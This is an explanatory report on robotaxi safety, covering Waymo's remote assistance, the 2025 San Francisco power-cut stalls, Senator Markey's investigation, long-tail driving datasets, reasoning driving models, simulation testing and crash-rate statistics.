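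There is no sign that the new, more assertive driving style has led to more injuries. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that at the end of 2025, Waymo had 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark. Six months and about 100 million miles later, it had 93% fewer. If assertive driving had made the cars much more dangerous to pedestrians, the gap should have narrowed.

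Close calls are harder to measure. CNN (2026) reviewed police reports, calls for service and city council meeting records, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had trouble with everyday situations. San Francisco residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs, according to a summary by SFist (2026). Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. It also gave CNN videos of its cars swerving at the last second to avoid people.

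Waymo is right about the fraction, but CNN could count only reported incidents, and pedestrians who jump back from a car usually walk on without reporting it. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could produce a much better count. Federal and state rules don't require it to track near misses fully, and an Arizona bill to require such reports failed.

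## Remote human help

A remote worker can advise a self-driving car when its software is uncertain what to do. The worker in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin was doing this job. Aurora runs driverless lorries, and its staff might advise on an unusual road closure, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The lorry follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.

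### How a car asks for help

A robotaxi's software might estimate a 60% chance that the left lane is closed at road works where some cones have fallen over. That is too uncertain to act on, so the car slows down and sends a question to a remote worker. Waymo's cars also request help as an extra check when the software is confident enough to proceed, according to the company's letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who investigated remote assistance in 2026.

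Waymo's system passes a car's request for help to an available worker with the right certification. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the worker has live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The request might be to identify which lane the cones close. The worker can answer it, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or draw a suggested path. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker guides a car into a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a truck through a narrow street.

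The automated driving system stays in control while it waits for an answer. Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most of its questions before the answer arrives. The car can also reject or delay a suggestion. In another of Waymo's examples, a cyclist was about to ride into the suggested path, so the car held off following it.

This safeguard works better when a worker suggests a path than when a worker answers a factual question. Software can detect a cyclist whatever the worker suggests, but the car in Austin sent a query about the school bus's signals because its software was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), cites the school-bus incident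 as a reason to doubt this.

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. The Waymos that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix failed to do so.

### Advice and remote steering

In remote steering, also called teleoperation, a person controls the steering, accelerator and brakes over a video link. Delays matter much more than when the person only gives advice. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and a command takes another quarter of a second to return, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres before the command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 10 mph, it travels 2.2 metres.

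Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely in this way. They can take over only when the car has stopped or almost stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox said their staff can only give advice. Waymo said the same, but it has a tool that comes close to remote steering. If a car has stopped in a lane on a fast road, a specially trained worker can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

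Companies whose remote workers only give advice say the automated driving system remains responsible for all of the driving. This describes who controls the car, but it understates the workers' influence. In one case, a worker's one-word answer led a Waymo to drive past a school bus.

### If nobody replies

A car that gets no answer can keep driving, wait where it is or find somewhere safer to stop. Aurora says its lorries would do something like pull off the freeway. Waymo says its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't maintain a stable connection. But Waymo warns passengers on a help page that a car may "if necessary, stop in the road".

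Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that what a car does while it waits for remote help affects whether it counts as fully self-driving. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, it is at Level 4. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it is arguably at Level 3, where a system may rely on a person to take over when asked.

A slow answer can be harder to handle than a lost connection, because the car is still connected and may keep waiting for help. Engineers could set a time limit, after which the car would turn into a side street and park. That would clear the junction, but only if there was space at the kerb and the software's confidence level was high enough for the turn.

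### Why demand can jump

Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. On average, about 8 workers are busy at once (1,000 ÷ 120), so a company with 20 on duty has more than enough. If something then makes every car need help every ten minutes, the company needs 100 workers.

With only 20 operators, a long queue forms. They can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every 50 minutes. If the cars can't move until they get an answer, each one drives for ten minutes, waits for 39 and then gets one minute of help. At any moment, about 780 cars are waiting.

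A company that plans for average demand will have too few remote workers during a large power cut. Requests for help usually come at different times because cars meet different problems. A power cut presents hundreds of cars with the same problem at once, and because they run the same software, they all request help under the same conditions.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars also sometimes asked a worker to confirm that it was safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo added this check as a precaution in its early days, and that it had worked in smaller power cuts. In the December power cut, requests came in faster than workers could answer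 them.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, or about one for every four or five crossings. SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but if that figure comes from the same data, the number of cars was probably lower, since one car could have stopped several times.

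People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them. Waymos also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. It was arguably both, because Waymo had too few people to answer the cars' requests and had programmed the cars to request help that, in most cases, they probably didn't need.

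Other problems may have made the delays worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that companies may manage the queue of requests badly. If five cars are stuck in a line and workers answer the four at the back first, those four still can't move because the front car is blocking them.

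Tesla (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its own ride-hailing cars completed every trip that day. Those cars used driver assistance and had a person in the driver's seat, so this is little evidence of how well its robotaxis perform.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". Reducing requests for help can be more effective than hiring more workers. In the example with 1,000 cars, 20 workers could just about keep up if each car sent a request every 50 minutes instead of every ten. But more cars would then cross without a worker checking the decision, relying on their own predictions of whether cross traffic will stop.

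At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had trained its emergency hotline staff further and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, it declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had per car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. In January, a Waymo representative had refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's supervisors weren't convinced the promised changes were enough.

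The state also asked for more detail. In May, Waymo filed additional information on how it would keep passengers safe during disruptions, according to a Public Utilities Commission letter by Huneycutt (2026). California's 30-second deadline for answering emergency officials doesn't apply to queries the cars send to remote staff.

Handling dark traffic lights better would only partly solve the problem in an earthquake. Cars might also encounter rubble, crowds and closed bridges, perhaps without a mobile network. Companies need a way for cars to get off the road without help, because they can't hire enough people for every event like this.

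### Markey's investigation

Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026, and his office published the answers in March. The answers show that the companies differ widely in where their staff work and how long a signal takes to travel between the staff and the car.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
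| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, up to 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Up to 333 at worst |

Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Zoox said it can make fewer robotaxis available if its staff get too busy, which is a sensible precaution against a queue like the one in San Francisco.

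Markey's office criticised Waymo for being the only company to use staff overseas. About half of its remote assistance workers are in the Philippines, and they must have a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo said it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. The worker who made the mistake about a school bus was in Michigan, though unfamiliarity with American roads could plausibly matter for such questions.

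The report also overstates the importance of transmission delays. Sending a question to the Philippines and getting the answer back adds about a fifth of a second, while a person might need several seconds to understand the scene. The total time until the car receives an answer matters more, especially on the worst days. Waymo described the average only as "a matter of seconds".

None of the companies disclosed how often their cars get help. May Mobility said the numbers weren't comparable between companies and could be misleading. Waymo called them trade secrets, and also declined to list any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had no such incidents.

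Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, although he accepted that remote assistance isn't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill to set standards for staff location and qualifications, transmission delays and reporting.

### A safeguard or a hidden driver

Supporters see remote assistance as a sensible safeguard while companies work on the many rare situations that cars can encounter. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes it as extra information from a trusted source, which the car weighs before making its own decision. Companies can also use the remote workers' answers as training data, so that the car needs less help next time.

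In 2022, about 90% of Motional's requests for remote help concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, about 6% did. Growth in other requests could explain the whole drop only if they had increased about 140-fold, so Motional's cars have almost certainly become better at getting round obstacles. This doesn't show that they need less help overall. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen but gives no figures.

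Sceptics argue that people are still handling the hard cases. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman questions whether a car is really in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend". Markey similarly argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

Waymo has too few remote assistance workers for them to be doing most of the driving, even if they were never idle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is one hour of staff time for roughly every 340 miles, a distance that would take a taxi driver averaging 15 mph about 23 hours.

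Remote helpers could still be making most of the difficult decisions. If one mile in 1,000 were difficult and a person helped with every one, the cars would drive 99.9% of their miles unaided but none of the difficult miles alone. The number of requests per mile wouldn't show how much the cars depend on people either, because a car that asks for unnecessary confirmation would score worse on that measure than one that drives into a closed lane without asking for help.

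The most useful evidence would be a record of what the car planned to do before each remote worker's answer arrived. Companies could publish how often the answer changed that plan and how often the change was right, with separate figures for construction zones, police directions and other scenes. Readers could then judge whether the workers are mainly a backup for software whose plans are nearly always sound, or whether those plans are often wrong and the workers supply judgement that the software lacks. Markey asked the companies for the share of requests in which a person's input changed the car's plan, but none of them provided it.

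## Training and testing on rare situations

Self-driving cars would need less remote help if their software could handle a wider range of rare situations. Engineers search old recordings for such situations, train models that might reason through an unfamiliar scene, and build rare scenes in simulators.

### Searching recordings for rare scenes

The robotaxi developer Motional had about 10,000 hours of recorded human driving, which would take one person about five years to watch full time. In *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a team from Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, used a vision-language model (VLM) to search these recordings.

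The team cut the recordings into 30-second clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the front-camera video to rate each clip's difficulty from 1 (ordinary driving) to 10 and give it a category, such as road works. A clip with a strange object qualified only if the object made the driver brake, give way, stop or change lanes. Experts then checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail scenes. They marked the moment when the driver had to decide what to do and kept the ten seconds on either side. This produced 20,000 clips, or about 105 hours of driving, according to Kannan (2026) in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*.

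Gemini was right about 81.72% of the clips it selected. That figure doesn't account for rare scenes it missed, because the experts reviewed only clips scoring 5 or more. The rule about the driver's reaction could also exclude important scenes. For example, a clip wouldn't qualify if the driver missed a "ramp closed" sign and carried on at the same speed.

A collection chosen this way can't show how often anything happens on the road. Suppose 1,000 hours of recordings include 10 hours of road works, and a filter keeps 8 of those hours and 2 hours of other driving. Road works then make up 1% of the recordings but 80% of the collection. A planner that fails in a tenth of the collected clips would fail far less often in everyday driving.

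This imbalance can be useful for training. Construction zones make up a large share of *nuReasoning*, and when Huang and colleagues limited them to 20% of the training clips, their planner's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1 out of 100. Some of that fall may be due to having fewer clips. But training only on difficult scenes can make a planner worse at ordinary driving. The planner scored 73 on NAVSIM, a collection of mostly ordinary driving, while a version trained on NAVSIM scored 82. Differences between the two sets of cameras may explain part of the gap.

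Waymo's public long-tail dataset is smaller, with 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues supply video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. They withhold the last eight seconds of each test clip so researchers can't tune their planners to them.

### Two ways to score a planner

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and a program scores it, usually by its distance from the path the human driver took. The car never follows the proposed path. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the path and shows the planner the view from the car's new position.

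Suppose a planner's steering error would move the car another 10 centimetres towards a row of cones every second. The error stays at 10 centimetres in an open-loop test but accumulates in a closed-loop test. Unless the planner corrects itself, the car will be a metre off course after ten seconds and will probably have hit the cones.

A planner can also do well in an open-loop test without taking the road into account. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which software scored well on the nuScenes recordings just by extending the car's recent motion, without using any camera images. This works on most of a straight road but fails at a lane closure. Open-loop tests can also give good planners low scores, because the recording contains only one of the safe choices.

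Waymo's dataset reduces this unfairness by including expert ratings, from 0 to 10, of three possible paths for each scene. A planner scores well if its path is close to one the experts rated highly, even if the human driver did something else. This matters in emergencies, when the best path may briefly leave the road.

Wagner and colleagues use a similar method for KITScenes LongTail, their collection of 1,000 nine-second scenes. A path earns 10 points if it resembles an expert's, 7 if only the speed is wrong, 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction, 1 if it leaves the road, and 0 if it leads to a crash. Uncomfortable driving lowers the score by up to 2 points.

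For one planner in a simulator, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop results, compared with −0.45 for distance from the recorded path (negative because a larger distance is worse). Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results and distance for about 20%. The new score is clearly better, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

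### Models that reason in words

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Developers hope this will help a VLM's general knowledge carry over to unfamiliar scenes. The best-known open models of this kind are Nvidia's Alpamayo family. *Training Cars to Reason* says the original version takes two seconds of video from four cameras and the car's recent motion, then produces an explanation and a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

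*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the two main parts learn. The VLM learns to predict, piece by piece, written explanations that link a driving decision to its causes. A second network learns to produce paths by removing noise. If *a* is the recorded driving and *ε* is random noise, the network receives the mixture (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, with *t* chosen at random between 0 and 1, and learns to output *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded driving. In use, it starts from pure noise and reaches a path in ten steps.

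According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make the model's path match its explanation. The latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). NVIDIA says 32 billion are in the reasoning part and 2 billion in the part that produces paths.

On KITScenes LongTail, Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 out of 10 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.69, while the best model that didn't reason in words scored 3.52. None of them had trained on these scenes. These results support the idea that reasoning models transfer better, but the models also differ in size and training data, and another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13.

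Alpamayo 1.5 did worse on *nuReasoning*, scoring 50.5 out of 100. Planners trained on the *nuReasoning* clips scored between 55.7 and 73.1. However, the score depends heavily on similarity to Motional's drivers, and Alpamayo lost most of its points there. It avoided collisions about as well as the older planners.

### Whether the path follows the reasoning

A model can write that it will slow down and steer left because the right side of its lane is closed, but then produce a path that goes straight at full speed. Wagner and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used a small language model to classify the steering and acceleration described in each explanation, and a separate program to classify the same actions from the path. They then counted how many of the four actions in each scene matched.

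They also tested whether the steering and acceleration given in the explanation gave a better path than the model's own. A simple motion program turned these actions into a path, which they scored in the usual way. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Scenes where all actions matched | Score of the model's path | Score of the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
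| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Even the most consistent model's actions did not fully match its reasoning in half the scenes. This test is strict, though, because all four actions must match, and Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions. The classifier probably caused little of the disagreement by misreading explanations, because it was about 99% accurate on reworded English descriptions of the actions.

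The stated actions were better than the path for all ten models except the two Alpamayo models. Part of their loss may come from the motion program, since broad commands such as "steer left" leave out detail. Even the human driver's actions scored only 5.93 when the program carried them out.

Alpamayo's paths barely depend on its explanations. When Wagner and colleagues hid the explanation from the network that produces the path, Alpamayo 2's score went from 5.06 to 5.10, a difference small enough to be chance. Making the explanations nonsensical did only moderate harm. The most likely reason is that the path network also receives the VLM's internal data about the images, so it can produce a path without using the words. An engineer investigating a crash therefore can't assume that Alpamayo's explanation is the reason for what the car did.

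Written reasoning seems more useful for training a planner than for the planner to produce while driving. Huang and colleagues trained a planner on paths alone and then on paths with explanations, descriptions of the scene and the risks of alternative actions. Its score rose from 65.0 to 73.1, although it wrote no explanations during the test. In a separate comparison, a version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path scored 70.2, while one that didn't scored 70.9. Writing out the reasoning raised the time per decision from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 50 metres in 1.7 seconds. These were open-loop tests, so they don't show whether the trained planner would recover from its own mistakes.

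### Turning dashcam videos into simulated roads

A closed-loop test needs a scene the car can move through. Public simulators mostly use recordings from a few cities or hand-built scenes, but dashcams have filmed construction zones almost everywhere. *Dash2Sim* converts the videos in *ROADWork* into simulated roads.

Video from one moving camera isn't enough to determine the size of a scene, because a model street filmed up close could look the same as a real one. *Dash2Sim* therefore matches each video to street photographs with known GPS positions to set the scene's scale and location. Software then estimates the distance to each visible point, tracks the vehicles, cones and signs, and places them on a map. In a check on recordings with known positions, adding the street photographs raised the share of successful reconstructions from 43% to 100%.

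The reconstructed route can still be 3 to 9 metres out of place, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. The researchers test for such errors by replaying the human driver's path in the simulator. The driver got through without incident, so a low score on the replay suggests the scene or the map is wrong. They reconstructed 4,244 scenes and kept 2,201 for closed-loop tests.

Three planners that had learned from ordinary driving scored 18, 24 and 33 out of 100 in these tests. A planner with hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 58. Removing the other traffic made little difference, so the layout of the construction zone was the main problem. Poor perception can't explain the failures, because all the planners received the positions of objects directly.

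The scoring was strict because only the lanes the human driver had used counted as drivable. When the researchers allowed every lane on the map, the best planner's score rose to 69, but this also let planners use lanes the crew may have closed.

The scenes can also improve a planner. When the researchers trained OneVL, a model that produces paths from camera images, on 3,732 of them, its average sideways error in an open-loop test fell from 31 to 11 centimetres. Even training only on scenes from Los Angeles improved its paths in 15 of the 16 other cities, so construction zones are similar enough for training in one city to help in others.

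### Building construction zones from templates

Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, built their simulated construction zones from six layouts:

- one closed lane
- several lanes closing in turn
- a closed half of the road, with both directions sharing what is left
- works in the middle of the road
- lanes shifted sideways
- works on the shoulder

Each of the six layouts has one version with a clear view and another in which a vehicle ahead hides the signs and barriers. Mirroring each version left to right gives 24 scenarios. The software can place these on different roads and change the signs and lane markings to suit six sets of national or regional rules.

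The team also recorded 32 kilometres of driving on a route through one motorway construction site in Germany. On these recordings, planners trained only in the simulator produced paths that were 7.6 to 9.3 metres off, while those trained on the real site were off by less than a metre. Adding simulated scenes to the real ones helped further, reducing the share of one planner's daytime paths that hit something from 2.1% to 1.2%.

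Simulated zones therefore worked as a supplement to real recordings but not as a substitute. It is unclear how well this would carry over to another site, because the real training and test clips came from the same site.

Xie and colleagues also compared two planners, UniAD and VAD, in both kinds of test. On the real recordings, VAD had slightly fewer collisions. In the closed-loop simulator, their overall scores were almost equal (0.65 and 0.63 out of 1), but UniAD completed more of its routes while VAD committed fewer infractions. This trade-off couldn't have shown up in an open-loop test, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

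### Generating scenes that nobody has recorded

*Dash2Sim* needs a video of the scene and *WorkIng* needs someone to design it, but the Waymo World Model can generate a scene from a written description, such as a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge variety of videos and generates interactive 3D worlds. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

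Engineers can also rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or replay a real drive with the car behaving differently. For example, if the car gave way to someone, they can use the simulation to check whether it could safely have gone first. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The company has published no measurements of how realistic these scenes are, and there may be no real lidar data to compare the strangest ones with. A car that stops for a generated elephant might not recognise a real one. Errors in a generated scene would matter more if it included a police officer, because turning the officer's arm by a few degrees can direct a gesture at a different lane.

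Waymo could test the model by recreating events that its cars have recorded and checking whether the software makes the same decisions in the copy. This would provide evidence about scenes similar to the recorded ones, but less about very different scenes, such as tornadoes.

### Making dangerous events more common

Measuring a low crash rate takes a huge number of miles, whether in a realistic simulator or on the road. Testers can save time in the simulator with importance sampling, which means making dangerous events more common and then giving each crash less weight.

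Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is then one per 100,000 encounters, so ordinary testing would need about 5 million encounters to record 50 crashes.

Now suppose the testers make the car in front brake hard half the time. They need only 1,000 encounters to get about 500 cases of hard braking and 50 crashes. Hard braking is 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 50/5,000 = 0.01 crashes in 1,000 encounters, which is again one per 100,000.

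Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to simulated motorway traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. Changing the behaviour of every vehicle at once would make the weights unreliable, so they changed at most one vehicle's behaviour at a time. At each moment, their software multiplied the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash. If a nearby vehicle had a dangerous option, the software made that option more likely. It adjusted fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the self-driving car.

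In tests of two simulated self-driving cars on 400-metre drives, the number of drives needed to estimate the first car's crash rate to a set precision fell from 44 million to 87,000, a factor of about 500. The number for the second car fell from 141 million to 23,000, a factor of about 6,000.

The time saved depends on how well testers can guess which manoeuvres are dangerous. They usually don't know exactly how the car's software behaves, so Feng and colleagues used a simpler driving model in its place. If the real car has different weaknesses, the tests will concentrate on the wrong manoeuvres and save less time.

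The result also depends on the natural probabilities. In the example above, if drivers brake hard twice as often as the testers assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. Feng and colleagues took their probabilities from recordings of motorway driving in dry weather and daylight, which don't show how often a pedestrian steps into the road or an officer waves a car through a red light. Importance sampling can measure known dangers quickly, but it can't find dangers that the simulator leaves out.

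### What has reached cars on the road

Most of these results come from research that has not yet changed how robotaxis drive. The planner scores in *nuReasoning*, KITScenes LongTail, *Dash2Sim* and *WorkIng* all come from recordings or simulators.

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for self-driving cars, has used importance sampling with real test vehicles. It trained virtual traffic using only the dangerous moments in driving data, so test vehicles encounter many more rare events in the same amount of time. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the work focused mainly on moving objects and the shape of the road, and could be extended to weather.

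Alpamayo is available for commercial use, but Nvidia designed the first models to teach smaller models rather than to run in cars, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*. One reason is speed. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that writing the explanation takes 78.5% of the first version's computing time. Carmakers could drop the explanations and keep the better paths, which would fit the finding that the paths hardly depend on the explanations.

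Waymo's simulator has the clearest link to cars that carry passengers. Waymo says its software drives billions of simulated miles and practises rare situations there before encountering them on the road. It announced the World Model in February 2026, and its cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes in November. Waymo hasn't said whether it had simulated such closures, so outsiders can't tell whether the simulator failed to reproduce the problem or engineers never tested for it.

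## What crash statistics show and leave out

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. Waymo's figures imply that about 3 crashes over that distance killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had. They also imply about 183 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 for human drivers.

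### The human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculated the human figures the same way as for pedestrian crashes. But they didn't correct the serious-injury total for unreported crashes, so the 95% may slightly understate the difference.

They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes every 100 miles has the same rate as these drivers, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles.

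The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a lower rate doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those people drive.

The benchmark also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The 95% and 82% figures therefore don't cover freeways, where its cars kept entering construction zones. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human figures come from the same cities, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the results may not hold on country roads or in snow.

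### Checks by outside researchers

Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Other companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but without their mileage nobody can calculate how often they crash.

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Many of these reports describe trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park, so the researchers read the accounts and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 genuine crashes on public roads.

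Driverless Waymos had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The researchers had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own accounts of the crashes.

About half of the Waymos in those crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This partly explains why injury crashes fell even further, by 81%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, so empty cars can't explain the whole improvement.

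Insurance claims provide another check, since the people making them don't work for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study, written partly by Waymo staff, that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reductions were almost as large when compared with human drivers in recent car models, so newer safety equipment doesn't explain them.

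Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the benchmark used for San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury benchmark nearly matches the IIHS rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it is about 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. Much of the gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems more sensible, but using the lower San Francisco rate would shrink the estimated overall reduction from 82% to about 71%.

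### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a robotaxi fleet has the same death rate, *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is 3.0, which gives *n* = 3.0/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives this far without a death, its death rate is therefore, with 95% confidence, no higher than that of human drivers.

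Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the distance needed, and they include a fatal crash. In January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. The Waymo was waiting at a red light. If that death counts, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. A second death would raise it to about 578 million.

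The national death rate is a poor benchmark here because it includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts a death once even if several vehicles were in the crash. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. On surface streets in the areas they studied, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over the distance Waymo drove.

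If Waymo's cars had one fatal crash, the chance of so few through luck alone is under 2%. With two it is 6%, and with three it is 15%. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but its total of about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone is consistent with any of these numbers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The drop in serious injuries is much too large to be luck, and is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, at least on city streets.

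Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but Jang points out that each software release can change it abruptly. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week needs about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo changed its software several times in 2026 in response to recalls alone. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at the same pace.

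### Comparing types of crash

Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that self-driving cars and people have without mileage data, so they can include every company. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort federal crash reports into 11 types. Jang compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of them driverless, with a national sample of crashes that people reported to the police.

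Left turns across oncoming traffic made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. For single-vehicle crashes with no other road user, such as hitting a pole, it was 19% to 56%. The crash types the language model assigned matched other fields in the reports only 74% of the time. Its errors biased the results against the finding about single-vehicle crashes, but Jang couldn't check the turning crashes as directly.

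Self-driving cars also rarely ran into the vehicle in front. For every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car, there were about 12 in which the self-driving car hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

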